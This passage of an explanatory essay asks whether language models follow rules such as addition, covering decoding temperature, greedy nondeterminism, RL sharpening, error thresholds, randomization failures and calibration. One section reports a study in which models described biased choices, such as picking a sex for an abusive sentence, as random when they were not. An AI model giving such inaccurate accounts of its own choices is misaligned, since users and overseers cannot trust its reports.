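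For a rule like addition, the modal answer is the most natural of the three choices, since addition determines the total but not how to phrase it. Using the modal answer requires first deciding which texts count as the same answer, as with "125" and "one hundred and twenty-five". An answer can also be modal without being likely. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) observes that a model can give the correct answer more probability than any single incorrect one and still usually sample an incorrect one. If 125 had a probability of 0.30 and fourteen wrong totals had 0.05 each, 125 would be six times as likely as any other total, but the model would still be wrong 70% of the time.

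### Greedy decoding as the rule

Many people who want to know what a model "really" answers set the temperature to 0, which means greedy decoding. A reasonable argument for this is that whether a sampled model prints 115 depends partly on a random number the decoder draws, which is not part of anything the network learned about addition. Greedy decoding removes that randomness and leaves a function from inputs to texts, which is the kind of thing people ordinarily take a rule of arithmetic to be.

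But greedy decoding also discards the strength of the preference. A model that gives 125 a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.999 produce the same greedy output. Under sampling, the first errs about half the time and the second about once in a thousand. If reliability matters to whether a model has a rule, an investigator who sees only greedy outputs lacks the probability she needs to distinguish these models. She also can't see the 0.08 probability on 115.

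The function is also less stable than it looks. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in naming Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

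The underlying reason is that computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. On a computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab traced the varying outputs to batch size. A server processes several users' requests together, and its routines split up their additions differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can alter the last digits of a user's logits. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that a graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication gives exactly the same result every time.

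When the company substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 with the best version of the new routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies the same cause and describes adding the fix to SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

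The figure of 8 in 1,000 is how often rounding decided between two tokens whose scores were presumably almost equal. It isn't a slip rate or an estimate of the network's probability for "New York City", because the decoder drew nothing at random. Neither text was wrong, since Queens is part of New York City. But near-ties are a problem for treating greedy decoding as the rule when the choice between the tokens matters. If a model gave 125 and 115 almost equal logits, its greedy answer, and therefore the "rule", would depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment. Batch-invariant routines make the answer repeatable by fixing an order of addition, but there is no more reason to think that this order represents what the model learned than that another does. In the original example the logits are 4.50 and 2.08, a gap far too wide for this kind of rounding to close.

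Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stochastic CHAOS*, arguing that greedy decoding hides abilities present in the distribution. They gave a range of open models a few labelled examples and asked them to classify online reviews and Reddit comments by sentiment or sarcasm. They then compared the greedy label with the most common label among 16 samples. For most models, the greedy label was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate. They attribute the gap to a "hidden majority", in which most of the sampled texts reach the correct label but the greedy text does not.

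The six openings that lead to 125 show that a hidden majority is possible. The size of the reported effect is harder to trust. If a label is a single token, the greedy label is also the most probable one at every temperature, so there can be no hidden majority. The effect requires labels with several wordings or some text before the label, and a short classification task leaves limited room for either. Joshi and colleagues also define the greedy text as the most probable whole text, which the example with A and B shows to be wrong. They label their plot of accuracy against number of samples a placeholder. They compare one greedy text with a vote among sixteen samples, which doesn't show that a single sample would do better than greedy decoding.

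There is a little evidence on the other side. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek models on a puzzle about two trains and found that the greedy answers appeared to match the solutions to which the models assigned the highest probability. The evidence is weak because they used only one puzzle and measured the correct solution's probability under a different prompt, which already included the solution.

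The argument against greedy decoding holds in principle even if the gap turns out to be small. A wrong greedy answer doesn't show that the model lacks the rule, because most of its probability may lie on texts that follow it. A correct greedy answer is also not enough to show that the model has the rule, since sampling may still produce texts that break it. Joshi and colleagues make this point about safety tests, where a model can look harmless at temperature 0 but produce harmful texts when sampled enough times.

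### The whole distribution and the standing of temperature 1

Taking the entire distribution as the rule avoids these problems. It preserves the difference between a probability of 0.51 and one of 0.999, and it changes little when rounding reverses a near-tie. Joshi and colleagues imagine a model completing a recipe with "eggs" at 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. If rounding swaps those two figures, greedy decoding picks "butter" instead of "eggs", though the distribution barely changes.

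The defender still has to say which temperature she means, and 1 is a good choice for a model that has learned only to predict text. Training penalizes such a model at each token by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in the training text "68 + 57 =" continues with 125 in 90% of cases, with 115 in 8%, and with two stray answers in 1% each. A model whose probabilities match these proportions has an average penalty of about 0.39. Sharpening the probabilities to T = 0.5 raises the average to about 0.58, because the model then gives too little probability to 115. Flattening them to T = 2 raises it to about 0.55. No other set of probabilities has a lower average penalty than the matching one, so T = 1 is the setting at which the model's output is its best estimate of how text continues.

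This makes T = 1 special for predicting text, which is different from being special for arithmetic. By the standard of its training, this model is exactly right to give 115 a probability of 0.08, and a model that never produced 115 would be wrong. A defender of the distribution view may accept this and say that such a model's rule was never addition. Some rules do prescribe chances, and following them means giving a spread of answers. But anyone who claims that this model follows addition has to get the standard of correctness from somewhere other than the distribution.

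The view also has a version of the problem that defeated the top-answer definition. The network's output for a given input is always its own output distribution, so if that distribution is the rule for that input, the network can't break it. If the network gave 115 a probability of 0.3, then 0.3 would be what the rule required, even if a defender of the view wanted to call it a mistake. She could appeal to the proportions in the training text, or to the probabilities the model gives to similar sums, but both standards come from outside the distribution she started with.

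### Temperature 1 after reinforcement learning

Many models no longer stop at predicting text. In reinforcement learning, engineers have the model produce texts, score them with a reward (often by checking the final answer automatically), and adjust the network so that high-scoring texts become more probable. Many versions of this training also penalize the model for moving away from the base model. Talwar and colleagues give the distribution that such training aims at:

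p_new(x) = p_base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here r(x) is the reward for text x, β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to its starting point, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the temperature T is 1, the reward is 1 for 125 and 0 for anything else, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the probability of 125 by e², about 7.4. After rescaling, the probability of 125 rises from 0.90 to about 0.985, and the probability of 115 falls from 0.08 to about 0.012. With β at 0.25, the probability of 115 falls to about 0.0016. The engineers' choice of β changes the exception rate much as an operator's choice of temperature would, and the new probabilities no longer estimate how often people write 115.

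A reward for correct answers can change which answer is most probable, which lowering the temperature can't do. For 19 + 19, the model that drops carries gives 28 a probability of 0.95 and 38 only 0.03. Lowering the temperature would make 28 even more probable. With a reward of 1 for 38 and β at 0.25, the formula raises 38 to about 0.63, making it the most probable answer. The example leaves open whether real reinforcement learning mostly changes a model's most probable answers, as it would here, or mostly makes them more probable.

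Several analyses suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens what the base model already does, at least for reasoning. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes recent work in which the gains from reinforcement learning resemble sharpening, where probability concentrates on texts the base model could already produce. Karan and Du tested this idea by sharpening base models without training them. Their sampler writes a block of text, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version, favouring whichever version is more probable under the sharpened distribution. They compared this method with training on competition mathematics using GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The table gives the percentage of problems that one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved on MATH500,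 a set of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| What Karan and Du sampled from | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 |
| Base model at low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 |
| Base model with power sampling, α = 4 | 74.8 | 57.3 |
| Model after GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 |

The base model has the same weights in all three rows, but its math score varies by 25 points depending on which distribution is sampled. Karan and Du also found that the trained model's responses to MATH500 were concentrated where the base model's probabilities were highest. An investigator who sampled the base model only at T = 1 might have wrongly concluded that it lacked methods that appear in its more probable responses.

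Talwar and colleagues dispute part of the explanation. They show that samplers like this one don't reach the power distribution in a realistic amount of computing time, and that in practice they behave like a search for high-probability texts. With Qwen2.5-7B, a sampler designed to approximate the power distribution solved 70.6% of MATH500, while a crude alternative that repeatedly kept and copied the most probable partial texts solved 70.0%. When they trained models to match the power distribution closely, an instruction-trained Qwen model scored 78.4%, up from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling, but Phi-3.5-mini did worse than with the cruder sampler. Sharpening therefore helps where the base model's preferences already favour good answers. These models are all small, and the experiments don't settle whether reinforcement learning gives the largest models methods that their base models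 lacked.

After reinforcement learning, T = 1 loses its original justification, because the model is no longer trained to match the proportions in any text. But it may gain a new justification. Reinforcement learning improves the average reward of texts drawn from the model, so it optimizes the distribution at whatever temperature the engineers used to draw them. If they used T = 1, there is still a reason to choose that temperature. But Talwar and colleagues, in training models to match the power distribution, sampled and scored them at T = 1/α throughout. With α = 4, training therefore optimized the distribution at T = 0.25 and changed the one at T = 1 only as a by-product.

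Training can also build sharpening into the weights to varying degrees. *Sharpen Without Search* reports that changing one coefficient in its method raised the exponent the model absorbed from 1.19 to 2.02. For a one-token answer, an exponent of 2 has the same effect as halving the temperature. Two models could therefore have learned the same thing about carrying and still assign very different probabilities to the answer 115 at T = 1, because their engineers chose different coefficients. To compare their exception rates, an investigator would need to know how each model was trained, which companies often keep private.

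The most defensible practice is to report the modal answer for each input and its probability, at a stated temperature, and to treat both as evidence about the model's rule, though neither is a good definition of it. T = 1 is a sensible default only because it leaves the network's output unaltered.

### How many exceptions a rule can bear

Whatever temperature she chooses, the investigator will find some probability on wrong answers, because the exponentials in the softmax are never zero. With only two options, the probability of the wrong one depends on the gap between their logits:

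p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(gap))

A gap of 10 gives an error probability of about 0.000045, or 45 errors in a million draws. A gap of 20 gives about two in a billion. Only an infinite gap would give zero, and a network with finite weights can't produce one. A computer may round a very small probability down to zero, depending on how it stores numbers.

A decoder can exclude tokens entirely, which the softmax can't. Under top-k sampling, the decoder keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, the hypothetical one-token model would never give a stray answer, but it would still give 115 about 8% of the time. With k = 1, which is greedy decoding, it would never give 115 either. An operator can therefore remove the exceptions by changing a setting, but the network stays the same, so it would be odd if the new setting turned a tendency into a rule.

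If no violation has a probability of zero, then a language model can have a rule only if rules tolerate exceptions at some rate. We could set a threshold and say that a model follows addition if it gives the sum at least, say, 99.9% of the time. With only two possible tokens, a logit gap of 10 would easily meet this threshold, since the chance of error would be about 45 in a million. But the result depends heavily on whether the threshold applies to each wrong token or to all of them together. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens offers about 100,000 ways to go wrong at each step. If each wrong token had a logit 10 below the right token's, their probabilities would add up to about 82%. Keeping the total chance of error at 45 in a million would take a gap of about 21.5.

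Errors also accumulate over a text. If the chance of an error is 45 in a million at each token, the chance of at least one error is about 4% over 1,000 tokens and 36% over 10,000. The same model would pass a 99.9% threshold on each token and fail it on any long calculation. Raising the temperature also makes errors more likely, because doubling it halves the gap. With two options, a gap of 5 gives an error rate of about 0.7%.

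One threshold, probability 1, has a principled argument behind it. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) represents a model's behaviour by a set of possible situations with a probability distribution over them, and counts the model as committed to a claim only if the claim holds with probability 1. If several claims each have probability 1, so does their conjunction, and so does anything that follows from it. No lower threshold guarantees this. For example, a model that is right with probability 0.99 on each of 100 independent sums gets all of them right only about 37% of the time. At a threshold of 0.99, it would count as following the rule of addition for each sum but not for all 100 together. This is a serious defect, because a rule of addition is supposed to govern all sums at once.

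But with a threshold of 1 on outputs, a language model would follow no rule that its softmax leaves any chance of violating, and people wouldn't follow rules either, since everyone who adds makes occasional mistakes. Alpay and Alakkad avoid this result by applying the threshold to the model's underlying state instead. A separate decoding kernel turns that state into outputs, and it may give some probability to malformed text even when the state determines a unique answer. Their scheme therefore allows for a model whose state is entirely settled on addition but which prints 115 as the answer 8% of the time. It also allows for a model whose state is divided between addition and a carry-free rule, and whose kernel reproduces each rule's answer faithfully. Both have the same output distribution, so the strict threshold is coherent but can't be applied by measuring outputs. Alpay and Alakkad also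 describe their scheme as an external representation of behaviour and make no claim about what happens inside the network.

They also explain why a looser threshold can mislead. A quantity that rises smoothly as models grow will appear to jump if it is scored only by whether it has passed a fixed level. When they had several models produce answers with multiple fields, and counted an answer as correct only if every field was correct, the score stayed near zero until one model suddenly succeeded. A graded score for the same answers rose gradually. The choice of level matters too. If the shortfall from certainty is inversely proportional to a model's size, reaching 99.9% takes a model ten times as large as reaching 99%. A claim that a model had acquired the rule of addition on passing one of these levels would therefore reflect the choice of level.

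People who use models can have good practical reasons to set error thresholds. A shopkeeper might accept one wrong total in a thousand, and an engineer who runs a million unattended calculations might not accept 45 wrong results. These thresholds depend on how much harm mistakes would do, which can change while the model stays the same. They determine whether a model is good enough for a purpose, but it is hard to see how they could determine whether it follows a rule.

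A rate also doesn't show where the exceptions fall. Suppose one model gives 115-style answers with a probability of 0.001 on every sum that involves a carry. Another always drops the carry on one such sum in every thousand and never on the rest. Both have an average error rate of 0.1% on sums with carries. The first model's mistakes are scattered, and taking the most common answer across repeated samples would remove them, while the second has a small set of sums on which it reliably adds without carrying. No threshold on the average can separate the two models, so an investigator who wants to know which kind of error a model makes has to examine its probabilities sum by sum.

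## Checking whether the rule itself prescribes probabilities

If a user asks a model to answer "heads" or "tails" with equal chance, it would not follow the instruction by always giving its most probable answer. Such instructions are the strongest case for treating the whole distribution as the rule, because the rule itself states how often to give each answer. By contrast, a user who asks for 68 + 57 wants 125 every time, not 115 in eight cases out of a hundred.

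### What counts as breaking a rule about chances

Greedy decoding can't follow this rule, because it gives the same answer every time the user asks the question in a fresh conversation, unless rounding changes the result of a near-tie. Sampling can follow the rule exactly. If the network gives each word a probability of 0.5, the decoder is equally likely to pick either word at any temperature T, because equal logits remain equal when divided by T. Temperature does matter if the instruction is to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A network that gives A a probability of 0.7 follows this instruction at T = 1, but the decoder picks A about 84% of the time at T = 0.5 and about 60% of the time at T = 2.

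No single answer can break the rule, since it allows both heads and tails. An investigator who can see the output probabilities can check a one-token answer directly. Otherwise she needs many answers. Suppose she gets 60 heads in 100 independent answers. If the chance of heads is one half, the probability of 60 or more heads is about 0.028. Doubling this to include results of 60 or more tails gives a two-sided exact p of about 0.057, slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

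That result doesn't show that the model is fair. If its true chance of heads were 0.6, a test on 100 answers would detect the bias only about 46% of the time. With 600 heads in 1,000 answers, the p-value would be less than one in a billion. Even that would only be evidence of bias, because a fair coin can produce any sequence.

Strict alternation (heads, tails, heads, tails) gives exactly 50 heads in 100 answers, so it passes the frequency test, but anyone who has seen one answer knows the next. Every exact sequence of 100 fair tosses is equally improbable, so the investigator has to choose a feature to test beforehand, such as the number of switches. Independent fair tosses switch about half the time, and the probability of switching at all 99 opportunities is 1 in 2^99, or about 1.6 × 10^−30. Alternation breaks an instruction to give heads and tails equal chances whatever came before, although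 it would satisfy an instruction to say heads half the time.

### Asking models to produce chances

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each probability. At a stated probability of 45%, the model answered "1" in two of the 100 calls. It gave almost no 1s below 50% and almost all 1s above it. Raising the temperature to 2, the maximum allowed, had almost no effect, and seven other models showed the same pattern. At exactly 50%, Gemini favoured some words over others, such as "sun" over "moon". When Yang and Zhang lowered the favoured word's stated probability to 49%, Gemini never chose it.

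The stated number clearly affects the answer, but the behaviour fits a different rule, which is to give whichever answer the instruction makes more likely. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 calls, and switched to B when they swapped the two probabilities. It doesn't seem to have misunderstood the instruction, because it gave 0.7 and 0.3 when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call. When they asked for a coin flip, it gave heads 85% of the time.

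Training models to follow instructions seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues compared three small base models with their instruction-trained versions on five target distributions. They measured total variation distance, which for two options is the difference between the requested probability of one option and its actual frequency. The average distance was about 0.2 for each base model. For the instruction-trained versions, it was 0.34 for Llama, 0.45 for Mistral and 0.54 for Qwen.

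In one exception, the instruction-trained Llama missed a 70/30 split by only 0.02, closer than its base version came, although it missed a fair coin by 0.41. An investigator who tried only the 70/30 split might have concluded that the model could follow rules about probabilities. Finding out whether the frequency follows the instruction or happens to match it requires changing the requested split.

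Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. The models included Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. When these three reasoned before answering and the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies.

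Foster also had each model make ten choices in a row with its earlier choices visible. With equal chances, five of the six models chose the letter named in the instruction between 49% and 55% of the time. But they switched letters from one choice to the next 80% to 99% of the time, which is close to strict alternation. All 48 runs of Gemma 4, an open Google model, contained exactly five of each letter. Independent draws would split evenly in only about 12 of 48 runs.

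Models fail only in some cases. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models gave nearly equal numbers of heads and tails when prompted in one language but strongly favoured one side when prompted in another. Many models also chose four-digit PINs almost uniformly. So a model's success on one random task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

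Models' replies also sometimes describe a choice as random when it isn't. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) forced open models to choose, for example, whether a man or a woman was more likely to have written an abusive sentence. They asked each question twice, reversing the order of the options, and examined the cases where both replies contained words suggesting a random choice. Independent fair choices would agree about half the time. In these cases, OSS-120B, a 120-billion-parameter model, picked the same sex both times for 99.6% of the abusive sentences.

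Searching for keywords is a rough way to find such claims, so Marcuzzi and colleagues also told the models to answer randomly. Most still had a strong preference, though some came close to balance on some tests. But balance on average doesn't establish randomness, because a model that always chose the first option would also appear balanced when averaged over both orders of the options.

### Giving the model a source of chance

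The models in Foster's experiment matched the stated probabilities much more closely when they had a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probabilities and the frequencies each model produced when it reasoned before answering.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Expected from perfect randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|
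| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.80 | 2.13 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.65 | 2.69 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.50 | 3.00 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.63 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.37 | 1.37 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.74 | 1.04 | 1.3 |

Even perfect randomizing leaves a gap, because a finite number of draws rarely matches the stated probabilities exactly. A model that always chose the likelier letter, and split evenly when the chances were equal, would have an average gap of about 15.4 points. Without the tool, the models had average gaps at least that large.

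The tool also lets an investigator identify a mistake from a single answer. Suppose the instruction is to choose A with probability 0.7, and the model adopts the procedure "choose A if the number is below 0.7". If the tool returns 0.62, then B is a mistake. The rule about chances has become an ordinary rule for using a random number, and the randomness comes from outside the network. People use similar aids. In a game described in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), a human player learned over several rounds to randomize using prime numbers.

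### Mixed strategies in games

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. If the matcher plays heads 60% of the time, an opponent who notices can always play tails and win 60% of the rounds. Playing each side half the time removes this advantage, but only if the matcher is also unpredictable. If she simply alternates, the opponent can win every round. Game theorists call a plan to choose at random with set probabilities a mixed strategy. The game itself gives the player a reason to use a particular frequency and to avoid patterns.

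The right frequency can be different from the one a player finds tempting. Foster used a version of the game devised by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Column's prize for Left is u if Row plays Top and 2u if Row plays Bottom, and the prizes for Right are the reverse. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects

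Left: pu + 2(1 − p)u

Right: 2pu + (1 − p)u

Column's expected payoffs from Left and Right are equal only when p, the probability that Row plays Top, is one half. At any other p, Column does better by favouring one side. Row's prizes don't appear in this calculation, so raising Row's prize for Top and Left shouldn't change how often Row plays Top in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

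In practice it does. When that prize was eight times u, 96% of Goeree and Holt's human subjects chose Top, and Foster's models did so in 95% to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned first. Both groups chose Top far more often than equilibrium prescribes, however stable that frequency might be. But the players may not have been trying to follow equilibrium, since they may simply have wanted the large prize. Foster also cites studies in which professional tennis players and penalty takers, who play such games often and for high stakes, came closer to the equilibrium mix.

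A model can also produce the right overall frequency without randomizing. When both of Row's winning prizes were the same, Gemma 4 chose the first option listed in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Foster had listed each option first equally often, so each was chosen 50% of the time. Foster also read 16 of Gemma 4's replies to the versions with a larger prize. In each, Gemma 4 worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single choice. In one, it wrote, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. Having to pick one option in a single round is no reason to pick the same option every time the question comes up.

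### Variable rules in speech

Linguists have argued over whether ordinary speech follows rules that include probabilities. William Labov studied how speakers of African American English shorten or omit forms of "be", so that "she is here" becomes "she's here" or "she here". A traditional grammar could treat the shorter forms as optional and leave their frequency unexplained. Labov's 1969 paper, *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, introduced variable rules, which are optional rules whose probability of applying depends on the context. In 1974 Henrietta Cedergren and David Sankoff developed a statistical version that treated the frequencies in people's speech as a reflection of their competence.

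To measure such a frequency, researchers must decide which sentences give speakers a choice. *Rappin on the Copula Coffin* (1991) notes that nearly all researchers agree that speakers almost always pronounce "be" in full in sentences like "she will be here". Counting those sentences would lower the measured rate of omission even though people spoke no differently.

Kroch (1989), in *Reflexes of Grammar in Patterns of Language Change*, gives the logistic form that later studies of variable rules used:

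ln(p / (1 − p)) = k + a₁ + a₂ + …

Here p is the probability of one form in a given context, k sets its overall level, and each a is the effect of one feature of the context. A positive a makes the form more likely. The formula is equivalent to the softmax for two options, with the gap between their logits written as a sum.

One of Kroch's examples is the choice between "have" and "have got" in British English, which Noble counted in plays and similar texts. The statistical program Noble used reports each effect a as a weight w, where a = ln(w / (1 − w)). For 1900 to 1935, temporary possession had a weight of 0.66 and a concrete object had a weight of 0.58, so their effects were about 0.66 and 0.32. Suppose k is 1.39, which alone would give "have got" a probability of 0.80. For a temporary, concrete possession, as in "I've got your umbrella", the sum is 2.37 and the probability is about 0.91.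 For a permanent, abstract one, as in "he has a good memory", both effects are negative, so the sum is 0.40 and the probability is about 0.60.

Critics denied that such a frequency could be part of a speaker's rule. Someone who says "I have your umbrella" hasn't made a mistake, even if most people would say "I've got". Someone who uses "have got" in 60% of such sentences hasn't made one either, even if her neighbours use it in 91%. As Kroch describes the standard view, a grammar specifies which sentences are possible, while how people choose among them belongs to the study of language use.

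In *On the uses of variable rules*, Sankoff and Labov (1979) replied to Paul Kay and Chad McDaniel's criticisms by reframing the issues in established statistical terms. Statistics can show that a variable rule's formula predicts speech well, but that doesn't establish that a speaker who departs from the formula has broken a rule.

### Competing grammars

Kroch explained this kind of variation as competition between grammars. On his account, speakers have access to two incompatible grammatical options, and a frequency reflects how often they use each one, not a percentage contained in either grammar. His main example comes from English between about 1400 and 1575, when writers moved from "looked never" to "never looked", and from questions like "suffered the Apostles?" to "did the Apostles suffer?" In Kroch's analysis, the older grammar moves the main verb to an earlier position in the sentence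 and the newer one doesn't.

His evidence was the rate of change. If one underlying choice is responsible, the new form may be more common in some contexts than in others, but its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), should rise at the same rate in all of them. The "have got" data illustrate this. The last column divides the odds of "have got" for temporary possession by its odds for permanent possession.

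| Period | Temporary possession | Permanent possession | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–1849 | 12% | 4% | 3.3 |
| 1850–1899 | 34% | 16% | 2.7 |
| 1900–1935 | 89% | 70% | 3.5 |

The gap in percentage points more than doubled, but the ratio of the odds changed much less. Kroch estimated the slope for the rise of "do" in five kinds of questions and negative sentences. The slopes ranged from 3.45 to 4.01 logits per century, a spread that chance could easily produce. A slope of 3.7 multiplies the odds of the new form by about 40 each century. The change from "looked never" to "never looked" had a slope of 3.76, although it need not involve the word "do". It would be surprising if separate habits changed at such similar rates.

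Some of this agreement depends on assumptions. To calculate the slope for "never", Kroch had to estimate how often writers put "never" early in the sentence for an unrelated reason. He chose 16%, and figures from 5% to 25% gave slopes from 3.38 to 4.32. In ordinary positive statements, the use of "do" rose more slowly, with a slope of 2.82, and matched the other contexts only after he assumed that writers who used the newer grammar chose "do" at a constant rate.

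Identical slopes would be evidence against a separate tendency for each context, but they wouldn't rule out a variable rule. The logistic formula also predicts a constant rate if k changes over time while the effects of context stay fixed, so a single rule with a slowly rising probability would fit the data as well as two grammars would.

Kroch's argument in *Morphosyntactic Variation* (1994) relies more on whether variation lasts. If a single grammar allowed both options, a language could keep them indefinitely. Kroch reports that none of the variation he and his colleagues had studied during syntactic change matched a stable alternation in another language, and that one option always eventually replaced the other. Pairs of past-tense forms with the same meaning, such as "dived" and "dove", also tend not to last. He uses dictionary citations to estimate their average lifespan at about 300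 years.

Some linguists might respond to such pairs by treating the principle that languages don't keep two forms for the same job as only a tendency. Kroch objects that this would "rob it of explanatory significance", because a tendency would itself need an explanation. He attributes the pairs to contact between dialects instead, and cites research finding that they were most common in English when northern forms were entering the written language. This historical evidence matters because, as he acknowledges, an appeal to dialects can be a last resort for saving a theory. A defender of variable rules could still reply that the probability in a single grammar had drifted towards 0 or 1.

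The answer 115 poses a similar problem, because a count of the model's answers can't separate slips from a mixture of rules.

### What could make a frequency wrong

A rule about chances needs a standard that still applies when the actual frequency changes. Someone asked to say "six" 30% of the time is getting it wrong if her chance of saying it is 25%. A loaded die that lands on six 30% of the time has no such standard, so it hasn't made a mistake if it wears down and the frequency falls to 25%.

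An instruction or the incentives in a game can provide such a standard. It is less clear whether variable speech has one. People might notice if a speaker used too many casual forms in a job interview, and a community that treated this as a mistake could have a rough rule about frequency. But that rule would be much less precise than one requiring "have got" in 91% of sentences about borrowed umbrellas.

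A standard of this kind also makes it possible for a network to break the rule, which it couldn't do if the rule were its own output distribution. If the instruction asks for heads half the time and the network gives heads a probability of 0.85 at T = 1, the network is off by 0.35, even if it gives exactly 0.85 every time.

If a user asks a model to simulate a class in which 8% of pupils forget to carry, then 0.08 is the right probability for the answer 115 to 68 + 57, and 0.03 is too low. If the probability is meant to express confidence that 115 is the correct sum, it should be calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities should match how often the answers are right. But someone who simply asks for 68 + 57 hasn't asked for a simulation or a confidence estimate, and addition doesn't prescribe how often to forget a carry.

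## Working out what a low probability means

Forgetting a carry is always an error in addition, so the 0.08 probability on 115 must come from something other than the rule. The model may be uncertain of the answer. If so, it should give wrong answers more probability on sums that are harder for it, such as long ones or ones with borderline carries, and less when it writes out its working first.

The model may instead be predicting how often people write 115. In that case, the probability of 115 should depend on who seems to be writing. For the same sum, it should be higher on a pupil's worksheet than in a bank's ledger. The model should also give mistakes that people make a higher probability than mistakes that only a network would make.

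Training may also have left the network unable to rule out 115 or any other token. Then 115, 438 and "banana" should all get about the same very low probability.

Finally, the low probability may come from a rival rule, such as adding each column and ignoring the carries. A similar share of probability should then appear on 28 for 19 + 19, and on the carry-free totals of other sums that involve carrying. The rival rule should not put any probability on a wrong answer for 42 + 57, because no column carries and both rules give 99.

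These explanations can overlap. People who write 115 have usually forgotten to carry, so a network might predict their mistakes by computing the sum without the carry. The rival rule would then be part of how the network predicts text.

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days when she gives an 80% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she gives. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes this example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. We can compare a language model's probabilities with what the text contains or with what is true.

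Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sums with a carry, and the writers dropped the carry in 20 of them. For each such sum, a model trained on this corpus gives the correct total a probability of 0.98 and the total without the carry 0.02.

| Answer | Probability from the model | How often the text continues with it | How often it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct total | 0.98 | 980 in 1,000 | 1,000 in 1,000 |
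| Total without the carry | 0.02 | 20 in 1,000 | 0 in 1,000 |

The model's 2% is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of text, but it is slightly too high as a measure of confidence in the arithmetic, because the carry-free total is never correct. If the model gave 115 a probability of 0.08 after training on this corpus, it would overestimate how often people make this mistake by a factor of four, and the corpus alone couldn't explain the figure.

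A model can be calibrated and still ignore useful context. Suppose that all 20 mistakes came from 500 sums on pupils' worksheets, and none from 500 sums in ledgers. A model that gives the mistake a probability of 0.04 on worksheets and almost zero in ledgers is also calibrated, and it predicts better. Its average training penalty is about 0.084, compared with 0.098 for the model that gives 0.02 everywhere. Training therefore favours a model that uses the context. If an investigator moves 68 + 57 from a worksheet to a ledger and the probability of 115 barely changes, the model is less likely to be predicting human error.

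### Why calibrated models make mistakes

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that a calibrated model will make mistakes even if its training text contains none. They are mainly interested in hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Their proof compares producing text with judging whether a text is valid. In the judging task, half of the examples are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random from all E possible errors. A language model can act as the judge by accepting any text to which it gives a probability above 1/E. With V as the number of valid texts, they prove that

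error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own texts pass the threshold of 1/E and how often texts from the training distribution do.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, the model produces that error with probability above 1/E, but the error makes up only 1/(2E) of the judging examples, which accounts for the factor of 2. If the judge rejects valid texts, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model still puts as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does, and valid texts below the threshold can hold at most V/E of it, so the rest must be on errors.

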